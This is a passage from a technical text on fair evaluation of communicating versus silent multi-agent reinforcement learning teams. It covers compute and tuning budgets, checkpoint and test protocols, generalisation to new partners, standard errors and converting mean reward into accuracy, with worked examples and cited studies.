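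For language models, the usual unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. A budget that counts only generated tokens leaves out the compute agents use to read messages. If each of N agents broadcasts one message of 20 tokens, the team generates 20N tokens and reads 20N(N − 1). With sixteen agents, that is 320 tokens generated and 4,800 read. Reading a token takes about as many operations as generating one, although it takes less time because the hardware can process many incoming tokens in parallel. Reading takes even more compute if the system reprocesses an agent's whole history whenever a message arrives. Reporting generated and read tokens separately lets readers decide how to weight them.

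### Tuning is part of the budget

The cost of the final training run is only part of what a result costs. For each condition,

total compute = settings tried × runs per setting × steps per run × cost per step

A setting is one combination of hyperparameters, the quantities the experimenter chooses before training, such as the learning rate. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hyperparameter search as the most computationally expensive part of research in the field. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes both the training budget and the tuning rules in the protocol needed to support a claim.

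Tuning belongs in the budget because it can improve performance, just as longer training can. A team with 50 settings to choose from will usually end up with a better one than a team with five. More trials also raise the best score by chance. Suppose that all the settings are equally good and that the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of five runs will average 4.7 points above the true mean, and the best of 50 will average 9.0 points above it. Retraining the chosen setting from new random starts removes this chance gain, but not the advantage of having searched more settings.

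A channel adds hyperparameters, such as the vocabulary size, the number of message rounds and the weight of any extra loss. Trying three values for each of two new hyperparameters makes a full search nine times as large. Under an equal budget, the communicating team has to search more sparsely or train for less time in each run. Δ(B) should include this disadvantage because it comes from having a channel.

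*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains agents to attack simulated computer networks, gives each algorithm the same tuning budget of 250 trials of up to 5 million steps, or at most 1.25 billion steps in total. The search can stop a trial after its second evaluation, at about 2 million steps, if it is doing worse than the median of earlier trials. This rule would be risky for communicating agents because their score may barely move until they find a code, so the search could reject a setting that would have succeeded at 3 million steps.

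Researchers often take settings from earlier publications instead. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) does so for most of the methods it compares, after checking that they still perform as expected. For two others, it runs searches of six and three settings. Its main experiments still required about 600 training runs and more than 5,000 GPU hours. Reusing settings is sensible at this scale, but the original searches also used compute, and may have used far more for one method than for another.

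Published compute totals often exclude tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately in each environment, training each combination of settings three times on one task and using the best one on all the other tasks. Their total of 138,916 processor hours excludes this search. In a test of communication, the silent agents need their own search, because settings that suit a network that receives messages may work badly in one that doesn't.

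### An example with 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

Suppose each training run may use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and a step is one agent's observation and action. Non-communicating agents use 10⁶ operations per step, so they can train for 1.2 billion steps. Communicating agents use 1.2 × 10⁶ operations per step, so they can train for 1.0 billion. Testing 20 settings per condition, with three runs per setting, takes 60 × 1.2 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for each condition. If the communicating agents need a search over 60 settings within the same total, each of their runs can last only a third of a billion steps.

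Suppose the silent team's accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, while the communicating team's accuracy rises slowly at first but ends higher.

| Steps | Non-communicating | Communicating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45% | 25% |
| 1.0 billion | 60% | 62% |
| 1.2 billion | 64% | 70% |
| 2.0 billion | 70% | 84% |
| 2.4 billion | 71% | 86% |

With 1.2 billion steps each, the communicating team wins by 6 points, but it uses 1.44 × 10¹⁵ operations, 20% more than the silent team. With 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations each, the communicating team completes only 1.0 billion steps and loses, 62% to 64%. Both comparisons are correct, but the first suits problems where experience is scarce, such as when every step takes place on a real robot, and the second suits problems where computation is scarce.

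The ranking at equal operations also depends on the budget. At half the budget, the communicating team has trained for 0.5 billion steps and the silent team for 0.6 billion, so the communicating team is at least 20 points behind. At double the budget, the communicating team leads 84% to 71%. The curves cross a little above 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

As long as both teams keep improving with training, a communicating team that loses at equal steps will also lose at equal operations, because it then gets fewer steps than its rival. A communicating team that wins at equal steps may lose its lead, so a win should be checked again at equal operations.

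The curves also cross in real experiments. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents that shared a log with equal numbers of independent agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Independent agents did better up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Beyond that, the teams did better, and teams of five eventually solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents.

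Every agent had the same allowance of moves in the game, but the teams generated nearly twice as many tokens, so equal moves did not mean equal computation. The extra tokens don't fully explain the teams' advantage, because above a 1% solve rate the teams needed fewer tokens than the independent agents to reach any given solve rate. On two of the games, Park and colleagues also cut each team member's allowance to a fifth, so that five agents together had as many moves as a single agent. These teams did worse than the single agent. The models received no training in teamwork for the experiment, so the teams' slow start came from coordinating at test time. Agents that have to learn a code also need extra computation during training.

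### Larger silent agents or smaller communicators

Agents usually need extra weights to write and read messages, and a larger network may do better even if it doesn't use the extra weights to communicate. In the example, at 8 operations per weight per step, the silent agents have about 125,000 weights and the communicating agents about 150,000. The experimenter can keep this difference, enlarge the silent agents, or shrink the communicating agents. All three comparisons in the table use 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per run.

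| Design | Silent agents | Communicating agents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sizes alone | 125,000 weights, 1.2 billion steps | 150,000 weights, 1.0 billion steps | Whether to add a channel to an existing system |
| Enlarge the silent agents | 150,000 weights, 1.0 billion steps | 150,000 weights, 1.0 billion steps | Whether a channel is a better use of weights than a larger network |
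| Shrink the communicators | 125,000 weights, 1.2 billion steps | 125,000 weights, 1.2 billion steps | Whether a channel is worth the capacity it takes from everything else |

Enlarging the silent agents guards against the objection that the communicating team won only because its networks were larger. In a network of fully connected layers, 20% more weights makes each layer only about 10% wider. But larger networks don't always learn better, and they may need a different learning rate. If the enlarged silent agents do worse than the original silent agents trained for an extra 0.2 billion steps, the original agents are the right comparison, because the silent team can use its compute budget in whatever way works best.

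Shrinking the communicating agents' networks suits applications with a hard limit on each agent's computation, such as small drones. This test is stricter because the agents lose capacity for perception and planning to make room for communication. A failure doesn't show that the messages were useless, because the smaller network may have been too weak to use them.

Methods with the same number of weights can require different amounts of computation, because agents can use the same weights to exchange messages several times per step. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) reports that a method with two message rounds converged quickly but ended up using nearly twice as much communication as versions with one round. Comparing these methods by training epochs would show the faster learning but not the extra communication.

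Methods that train several different models raise a similar problem. *Co-RL* (2026) trains two language models that supervise each other, which takes twice the parameters and training computation of a method where one model rewards itself. To match this, the researchers also trained both models separately with the self-rewarding method. They gave each approach eight attempts per test problem, split equally between the two models when they answered together. The pair that had supervised each other still did better, by 2.0% to 3.1%. A comparison involving a speaker and a listener with separate networks needs the same kind of matching.

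### Finding a code together

In the worked example, the communicating team starts slowly for a reason that a very small game makes clear. Take Lewis's game with two equally likely objects and a one-bit message. Suppose that the speaker sends the right bit with probability 1/2 + ε, and that the listener follows the bit with probability 1/2 + δ. The team succeeds if the bit is right and the listener follows it, or if the bit is wrong and the listener does the opposite. The probability of success is

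(1/2 + ε)(1/2 + δ) + (1/2 − ε)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 + 2εδ

Increasing ε by a small amount raises the success rate by 2δ times that amount. The speaker therefore gains from improving in proportion to how much the listener already listens, and the same holds in reverse. When ε and δ are both zero, the agents are in the same deadlock as in the game with four objects. When both are 0.05, the team succeeds in 50.5% of episodes, and the agents have to detect this gain of half a percentage point despite random variation between episodes.

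The problem is worse when one object is the target more often than the other. If it is the target in 60% of episodes, a listener who always names it is right 60% of the time. A message pointing to the other object should change the listener's choice only if messages are right more than 60% of the time, so until the speaker is that accurate, the listener does best to ignore the channel.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes this trap in general terms. If the task has a single best policy without communication, a listener should ignore any messages that are close enough to random. To encourage exploration, many training methods also reward agents for acting unpredictably, which keeps the speaker's messages close to random.

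They tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, two agents each see a handwritten digit. The speaker picks one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of the two digits. A listener that ignores the symbol can only guess the other digit, so its success rate is 0.1. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find the treasure but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search several tunnels to find it.

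The researchers added two training losses. The first favours positive signalling, meaning that the speaker's messages vary with what it has seen. The second favours positive listening, meaning that the listener's choice of action changes when messages are removed. Neither loss specifies which code the agents should use. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which useful communication emerged.

| Extra loss | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
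|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain in the digit task by making the best use of its partner's current behaviour. Without the extra losses, the possible gain stayed low for both agents throughout training. It rose first for the listener with the signalling loss, and first for the speaker with the listening loss. The product εδ predicts this pattern, since increasing either factor gives the other agent something to learn from.

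Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* that the extra losses need a lot of tuning for each task and have limited effect. In a comparison on a fixed compute budget, that tuning uses up part of the communicating team's budget. Even with both losses, many of the Treasure Hunt teams learned a poor code, for example one in which the speaker reported on only one tunnel.

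The larger choice of actions adds to the difficulty. In Treasure Hunt, five moves become 25 combinations of a move and a symbol. A network can choose the move and the symbol separately, without needing 25 outputs, but the reward still depends on the combination, and the agents have to learn which part mattered. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) attributes agents' tendency to ignore the channel to this credit assignment problem and to partners that keep changing as they learn.

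### Messages and noisy gradients

Messages can also slow learning by making each update less precise. Many algorithms estimate how to change an agent's policy from samples of the form

g = Q(h, a, m) ∇log π(a | h)

where h is what the agent has observed and done so far, a is its action and m is the messages. Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, and ∇log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The algorithm averages many such samples. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so if messages raise the variance by 50%, each update needs 50% more samples to be equally precise. Lin and colleagues point out that agents send random messages before they have found a code, which adds to a variance that is already high when several agents learn at once.

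Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) analysed one form of this problem mathematically in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, each agent has its own critic, and messages pass only between the critics during training. The agents choose their actions without messages. They compared this setup with a single centralised critic that sees every agent's history and action directly.

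Their first theorem assumes that messages convey the sender's information perfectly but that their form is partly random. Averaged over messages, the critics then give the same estimate as the centralised critic, so both methods have the same average gradient. Any one message can still push the estimate up or down. The additional variance is

E[ Var(Q over messages) × |∇log π|² ]

which is zero if the estimate does not depend on which message happened to arrive, and positive otherwise. The second theorem reaches the same inequality when noise corrupts the messages.

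Zhu and colleagues then derive a correction. The algorithm subtracts from Q a baseline that depends on the history and the messages but not on the action. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and can reduce its variance. The best baseline is

b(h, m) = E[Q |∇log π|²] / E[|∇log π|²]

where both averages run over the agent's possible actions. A second addition, a penalty, keeps the policy close to the one that the critic's estimates suggest. The researchers tested both additions in StarCraft battles and at simulated road junctions, with eight training runs per method. The table gives the standard deviation of the size of the gradient across runs, in hundredths. IPPO-Comm is IPPO with messages between the critics, and MAPPO, with its centralised critic, has none.

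| Task | MAPPO | IPPO-Comm | IPPO-Comm with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 11 units against 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| StarCraft, 5 against 6 | 2.40 | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| Road junction, medium | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Road junction, hard | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The additions reduced the spread on every task, and the improved IPPO-Comm had the highest win rate on three of the four StarCraft maps. The evidence that messages had increased the spread is weaker. Plain IPPO-Comm varied more than MAPPO on only three of the six tasks, although GAAC, another method with communicating critics, did so on five. The table also reports differences between training runs, while the theorems concern the variance of a single sample within a run.

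Neither the theorems nor the experiments compare communicating critics with the non-communicating version of the same system, in which separate critics exchange nothing. They therefore don't establish how much variance a channel adds for agents that would otherwise learn alone. They do identify one way even perfectly informative messages can make learning noisier, and they show that part of the added noise depends on the algorithm. A team that fails with a channel at a given budget might succeed at the same budget with a better baseline.

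### Measuring at several budgets

A result of no difference applies only to the budget tested. In the example with crossing curves, an experimenter who stopped at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations could correctly report that the channel did not help at that budget, but not that messages are useless for the task. A positive result is just as limited, because silent agents that learn slowly may catch up on a larger budget.

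It is therefore better to estimate Δ(B) at several budgets, each double the one before. The smaller budgets add up to less than the largest (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... < 1), so testing at all of them takes less than twice the compute of testing at the largest alone. Saving checkpoints from one long run takes even less compute, but can underestimate what a shorter run would achieve. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint taken halfway is saved before that happens.

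If there is only room for a summary, two figures are more informative than one. Papoudakis and colleagues reported each algorithm's highest average score at any point in training and its average score over all 41 evaluations. The second figure is higher when an algorithm learns quickly. If a communicating team has a higher peak but a lower average than a non-communicating team, it probably started slowly because it had to learn its code.

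A comparison should also count computation during training separately from computation during use. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (Groom, Groom and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow, although it doesn't study communication. The researchers trained a policy to rearrange the attacking players at football corner kicks to raise the chance of a shot. They compared it with random search and simulated annealing, which makes repeated small changes and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Both search methods need no training and start afresh for every corner.

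In the first comparison, each search method could use only as much computation per corner as the trained policy needs to produce its answer. In the second, each search method could use 970 evaluations per corner, a much larger allowance based on the 2.5 million training steps. The table shows how often each method beat random search's average result with the same allowance. SAC and PPO are two algorithms for training the policy.

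| Method | Search matched to the policy's use | Search matched to the policy's training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with SAC | 94.2% | 69.4% |
| Policy trained with PPO | 92.6% | 63.3% |
| Simulated annealing | 6.6% | 76.8% |

The trained policy is better for a club that wants quick answers for many corners, but simulated annealing is better for one that has time for a long search on each corner. Groom and colleagues report both comparisons, so readers can use the one that fits their situation.

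For communicating agents, the cost of training and then using a team for n steps is

C(n) = training compute + n × compute per step in use

In the worked example, a silent agent needs about 250,000 operations to choose an action after training, and a communicating agent needs about 300,000. Training accounts for most of the silent agent's total computation until it has acted for 4.8 billion steps. For a team that will be used for a long time, the 20% extra computation on every step matters more than equal training budgets, so a fair test also has to match the computation used after training.

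## How should the agents be tested, and how is accuracy worked out from mean reward?

When both teams have used up their training budgets, the experimenter has to measure J, each team's expected score in testing. Rewards from the end of training are a poor substitute. They come from familiar problems, and the agents are still exploring and changing while they earn them. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) adds that summaries of training reward mix up an agent's own learning, its teammates' adaptation and the scale of the reward. A separate test avoids these problems if the experimenter follows five steps:

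1. Split the problems into training, development and test sets before training begins.
2. Decide in advance which saved version of each team will take the test.
3. Freeze the agents' weights and switch off exploration, or state how much randomness remains.
4. Give both teams the same test problems.
5. Record and report every episode.

### Splitting the problems

Agents learn from the training problems. The experimenter uses the development problems to compare settings and catch faults, and uses the test problems only once, at the end. For example, before training began, Jha and colleagues generated 1,024 mazes for training, 32 for development and 32 for testing.

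The development set is necessary because an experimenter can overfit to test problems even if no agent has trained on them. Someone who tries 50 settings and keeps the one that does best on the test set has chosen it partly for luck on those problems. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) reports scores on the same episodes used to choose its hyperparameters, and acknowledges this weakness by describing the episodes as shared with development rather than held out. The bias is unlikely to cancel out in a comparison of communicating and non-communicating teams, because the communicating team has more settings to search.

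### Choosing a checkpoint in advance

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents' weights. Training may produce dozens of them, and reporting only the best one's score overstates how good the team is, just as it does with settings. Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and each plays 50 different test episodes. The best of the 20 scores will average about 90%. The overstatement is larger for a team whose accuracy fluctuates more, so subtracting one team's best score from the other's doesn't remove it.

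*CuraEval* (2026) shows how much the testing rules can matter. It compares robots trained on all the available demonstrations with robots trained on a selected 75% of them, using two kinds of policy, DP and BC-RNN. It first reported each robot's best checkpoint, with 50 test episodes per checkpoint, and later switched to the final checkpoint with 200 episodes.

| Policy and testing rule | All demonstrations | Selected demonstrations |
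|---|---|---|
| DP, best checkpoint | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| DP, final checkpoint | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| BC-RNN, best checkpoint | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| BC-RNN, final checkpoint | 67.2% | 66.2% |

Selecting demonstrations seemed to raise scores by 10.0 and 6.7 points under the old checkpoint rule, and to lower them by one point under the new one. With three training runs per policy, the one-point losses are well within the noise. The number of episodes and the evaluation seed also changed, so the checkpoint rule may not explain the whole reversal. The new rule is stricter, so it can't explain why DP with all demonstrations scored higher under it.

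The simplest safe choice is to test the final checkpoint. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions* reports every method after exactly 200,000 steps. This suits a comparison on a fixed budget because the final checkpoint reflects all the training in that budget. However, a team can get worse late in training, and the experimenter can guard against this by choosing the checkpoint on development data. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026), which trains robots for precision assembly, chooses checkpoints by their error in imitating held-out demonstrations, never by success in the test. This selection takes extra computation, which belongs in the tuning budget and should be equal for both teams.

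### Randomness at test time

During training, agents try actions that look unpromising. If they keep doing this in the test, the score will understate what they have learned. Suppose a task needs 20 correct moves and one wrong move ruins it. An agent that has learned the task perfectly, but still makes a wrong move 5% of the time because it is exploring, will succeed in only 36% of episodes, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If it must also send the right symbol at every step and makes mistakes there at the same rate, it will succeed in 13%. Exploration can therefore lower the scores of communicating agents more than those of non-communicating agents.

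In testing, each agent usually takes its most likely action, as in *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026), which compares ways of training agents for games and driving tasks. The same applies to messages. If training adds noise to the channel, or allows agents to send real numbers when they will only be able to send bits in use, the test should use the channel in its final form.

But removing all randomness can be unfair to silent teams. In the simplified maze with three branches, silent agents do much better when they pick branches at random than when they all take the same one. If they share one network and start from identical observations, they all have the same most likely action. A test without randomness would then send them all down the same branch and make the gain from messages look like 67 points instead of 20. When agents may need randomness to spread out, the experimenter should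 test both teams with and without it.

A language model's randomness depends on its temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each token with its learned probability. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12. Jha and colleagues trained at temperature 1.0 on both their tasks, then tested at 1.0 on number sorting and 0.7 on mazes. Readers need these settings to reproduce a result.

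### The same problems, and every episode

Testing both teams on the same problems prevents one from scoring higher just because it happened to get easier ones. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026), which studies teams whose members join at different times, tests every method and every training run from the same 200 starting positions.

Some of its standard errors are exactly zero because five separately trained teams had the same average score. As the paper explains, this doesn't mean that all episodes went equally well, and the statistics apply only to those 200 starting positions. Using a fixed set makes the comparison between teams more precise, but it doesn't show how they would do on a different set. To show that, the set has to be a large random sample of the problems that matter.

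The experimenter must also decide how to count interrupted episodes. Suppose a team plays 100 episodes, solves 70, fails 20 and crashes the simulator in 10. Its accuracy is 70% if crashes count as failures and 78% if they are discarded. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* excludes interrupted hardware runs instead of giving them a reward of zero. This is reasonable when the interruption has nothing to do with the agents, but misleading when, for example, a communicating team sends so many messages that it runs out of time. Reporting the number of interrupted episodes for each team lets readers calculate accuracy both ways.

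### New problems, new combinations and new partners

A held-out test may contain new problems of a familiar kind, familiar parts in new combinations, or partners that an agent has never met. A message code can work in one of these tests and fail in another.

In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2016), a speaker and a listener both see two images, and the speaker sends one symbol to indicate which is the target. The test scenes were new only as pairs, since the agents might have seen the individual images in training. The agents came close to solving the game even with only two symbols by comparing low-level features of the images, such as whether one number in the network's description was larger for the target. The researchers warned that such a code would be useless outside the game, which a test with the same kind of scenes could not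 reveal.

Two years later, *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) reported results for objects with several degrees of novelty. The speaker saw a list of an object's attributes, such as having a tail or wheels, and the listener had to pick the object out of five. The agents trained on 363 objects, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing. They also made up objects by drawing attributes at random, either in proportion to how common each one was or with equal probability. The columns give the maximum length of a message.

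| Objects | 2 symbols | 5 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 92.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| New real objects | 74.2% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Made up from common attributes | 39.3% | 40.5% | 47.0% |
| Made up from any attributes | 31.2% | 32.2% | 42.6% |

The paper's first results table contains only the top row, and a reader who stopped there would greatly overestimate how well the codes work on anything new. The top row also shows little of the benefit of longer messages. Going from five symbols to ten adds 0.3 points on familiar objects, 4.8 on new ones and 10.4 on objects made up from any attributes, so an experiment that tested only on training objects would find almost no benefit from a larger channel.

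In the same paper's games with images, test accuracy was within half a percentage point of training accuracy. The images showed many views of each combination of a few shapes and colours, so the test images were probably new views of combinations already seen in training. A small gap in accuracy is good evidence of learning only if the test data differ enough from the training data.

Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) used three test sets in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*. One agent sees a picture of an animal and the other has to find the matching written description. The first test set has new pictures of the 60 mammals used in training, the second has ten mammals the agents have never seen, and the third has ten kinds of insect. Results on a separate development set determine when training stops, so none of the test sets affects the choice of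 checkpoint.

Pairing agents with new partners is usually the hardest test of a code that two agents have invented together. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, Cope and Schoots had a teacher tell a student which of three things it had seen. Pairs that had trained together were always right. When the researchers paired teachers and students from different training runs, accuracy fell to 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Each episode opened with a phase in which both agents saw the same things while the teacher sent symbols, so new partners had a chance to agree on a code, but ordinary training gave them no incentive to do so.

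Cope and Schoots then randomly shuffled the meanings of the symbols in every training episode, so the student had to learn a new code each time. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%. A second method, which randomly replaced some of the teacher's symbols during training but not during testing, reached 98% at its best setting.

What should be new in the test depends on how people will use the agents. A team that always works together should be tested on new problems but doesn't need new partners. If agents from different training runs will work together, the experimenter should mix partners in both the communicating and non-communicating conditions, because agents that don't communicate can also rely on conventions they share only with their training partners.

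### A proposed standard, and whether anyone follows it

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning published from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they tested the agents or for how many episodes. Published scores for the popular algorithm QMIX differed widely on the same StarCraft battle, even among papers that used the same game version and training length.

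The choice of test problems could also change the conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison over 14 StarCraft maps, in which QMIX beat another algorithm, VDN. When they kept only six maps, a typical number and mix of difficulty, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. A researcher free to pick the maps after seeing the results could report either conclusion.

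They proposed these default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps, or 20 million for on-policy algorithms |
| Training runs per algorithm | 10 |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best policy found during training |
| Scores to report | Reward and a task-specific measure such as win rate |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals |

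With these settings, a run of 2 million steps includes 200 tests and 6,400 test episodes before the final test. Reporting the best of 200 noisy scores would badly overstate accuracy. The 320 extra episodes largely prevent this by testing the chosen policy again. Measuring performance on new problems still requires a separate set of development problems. Gorsane and colleagues noted that researchers commonly test StarCraft agents on the same map used for training.

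Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, extended the survey with 29 papers from April to December 2022. They found no meaningful change in the reporting of spread, and the share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. With so few papers, the drop could easily be chance. Researchers also wrote many of the papers before the proposal appeared in September 2022, so the survey provides little evidence about its influence. Singh and colleagues also mention a serious flaw in the original StarCraft benchmark. Its battles vary so little that agents can win by memorising what to do at each time step. Its creators have since published a more varied version.

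More recent papers follow parts of the proposal. *GARDEN* (2026), which uses AI to design rewards for cooperating agents, uses ten training runs per condition and held-out scenarios, although its researchers had looked at one of those scenarios in pilot work. *Coordination Matters* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals and reports how agents divided their tasks as well as how many they completed, but it uses five runs per method, as does *Cooperating with Future Collaborators*. *SACHI* (2026) uses the recommended statistics for combining results across tasks, but applies them to the average reward over the last 5% of training instead of a separate test. These four papers can't represent the whole field, but they show that researchers who know the recommendations still depart from them in ways that affect the results.

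### From mean reward to accuracy

Many papers report only mean reward, while a reader may want to know how often the team succeeded. In the simplest tasks, one can be worked out from the other. Suppose every successful episode earns a reward of s, every failed one earns f, and the accuracy is a. The mean reward is then

R = a·s + (1 − a)·f

Solving for a gives

a = (R − f) / (s − f)

or, in words, accuracy = (mean reward − reward for failure) / (reward for success − reward for failure). With rewards of +1 and −1, a mean reward of 0.6 gives (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8, or 80%. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is the accuracy. A difference in mean reward converts in the same way. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a communicating team that scores 0.1 more than a silent one succeeds in 5% more of its episodes, not 10%.

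The formula works only if every episode earns either s or f. In a game like the prisoners' riddle, an episode could also end without an announcement. If such an episode earned 0, a mean of 0.6 could come from true announcements in 80% of episodes and false ones in 20%, or from true announcements in 60% and no announcement in 40%.

### How precise is the figure?

An accuracy measured over n independent episodes has a standard error of

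√(a(1 − a) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy, which is what the same policy would score over endless episodes. About 95% of the time, the two are within two standard errors of each other. When two teams with similar accuracy play separate sets of n episodes, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 1.4 times that of either team's accuracy.

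| Episodes | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Standard error of the difference between two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 320 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

Testing both teams on the same problems can reduce the standard error of the difference in their accuracy. Let b be the share of problems that only the communicating team solves, and c the share that only the silent team solves. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n), where n is the number of problems. If the teams solve 80% and 70% of 320 problems, with b = 15% and c = 5%, the standard error is 2.4 points. It would be 3.4 points if each team were tested on a different set of 320 problems. Readers can calculate the standard error this way only if they know which problems each team solved, so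 this is another reason to publish the result of every episode.

Repeated attempts at one problem add less information than new problems. A team that tries each of 32 problems six times plays 192 episodes. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points if all 192 results are independent. If the team always gets the same result on the same problem, the repeats add nothing, and the standard error is 7.1 points, the same as for 32 independent episodes.

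The simple formula also fails at the extremes. For a team that solves all 32 problems, it gives a standard error of zero, although a team with a true accuracy of 95% would solve all 32 about one time in five. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* uses the Wilson interval, which handles such cases better. For this team, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 100%.

When rewards take many values, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of reward between episodes. He et al. (2026), in *ReForge*, checked this for programs that choose the quality of streamed video. Episode scores had a standard deviation of 1.70, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.019 over 8,192 episodes. Ten repeated tests with different evaluation seeds gave 0.026. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate, but the comparison is a quick way to check whether test episodes are less independent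 than they seem.

All these calculations treat the trained team as fixed. They leave out the variation between training runs, which is often larger.

### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 60% is impressive when there are 20 possible answers and poor when there are two. If a team knows the answer in a share k of episodes and guesses in the rest, with a probability g of guessing correctly, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g. Therefore

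k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

In two of the image games in Lazaridou et al. (2018), the agents had almost the same test accuracy. In one, the listener picked from 20 images and was right 93.6% of the time, which gives k = 0.93. In the other, it picked from two images and was right 93.4% of the time, which gives k = 0.87. When objects could have any combination of attributes and messages had at most two symbols, accuracy was 31.2%, which gives k = 0.14.

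For measuring communication, g should be the best accuracy a team can reach without messages, which can be higher than one divided by the number of choices. In the four-object game, g is 1/2 rather than 1/4 when the listener can see the target's colour. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a version of their game in which the wrong objects tended to be things found near the target in real scenes, such as a sheep next to a goat. Agents soon reached up to 40% accuracy by picking at random among the objects that belonged together, although there were five to choose from.

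The correction doesn't change which of two teams scores higher on the same task, because it divides the difference between their scores by 1 − g. It is mainly useful for comparing gains across tasks with different numbers of choices.

### When the conversion fails

In the lever game of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the communicating agents scored 0.94, which is the average share of the five levers they covered per game. Because this score gives partial credit, it doesn't determine how often they covered all five. They could have done so in anywhere from 70% of games, if every imperfect game covered four levers, to 92.5%, if every imperfect game covered only one.

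**Shaping.** Designers often add small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to a goal, to make learning easier. A team that always gets close can then outscore one that sometimes reaches the goal. Even the main reward may define success in an unexpected way. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) found that in 76% of the simulated lunar lander episodes that ran out of time, the craft was already standing still on both legs but had earned no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. When training the craft to land on one side of the pad, Yu recorded its landing rate separately from its reward.

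**Discounting.** Many algorithms multiply a reward by γᵗ if it arrives after t steps, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Suppose γ = 0.99, success earns 1 and failure earns 0. A team that always succeeds after 50 steps has a mean discounted reward of 0.61. A team that succeeds in only 70% of episodes, but takes ten steps each time it does, scores higher, at 0.63. If messages help agents finish sooner, discounted reward will rise even when accuracy stays the same. A penalty for every step has a similar effect.

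**Message penalties.** Some experiments subtract a penalty from the reward for each message. Suppose a communicating team succeeds in 85% of episodes and loses 0.01 for each of ten messages per episode, while a silent team succeeds in 80%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, their mean rewards are 0.75 and 0.80, so the formula wrongly gives the silent team the higher accuracy. If the experimenter recorded the number of messages, adding 0.10 back to the communicating team's mean reward gives the correct accuracy. The lower figure may still be the right one for someone who has to pay for messages.

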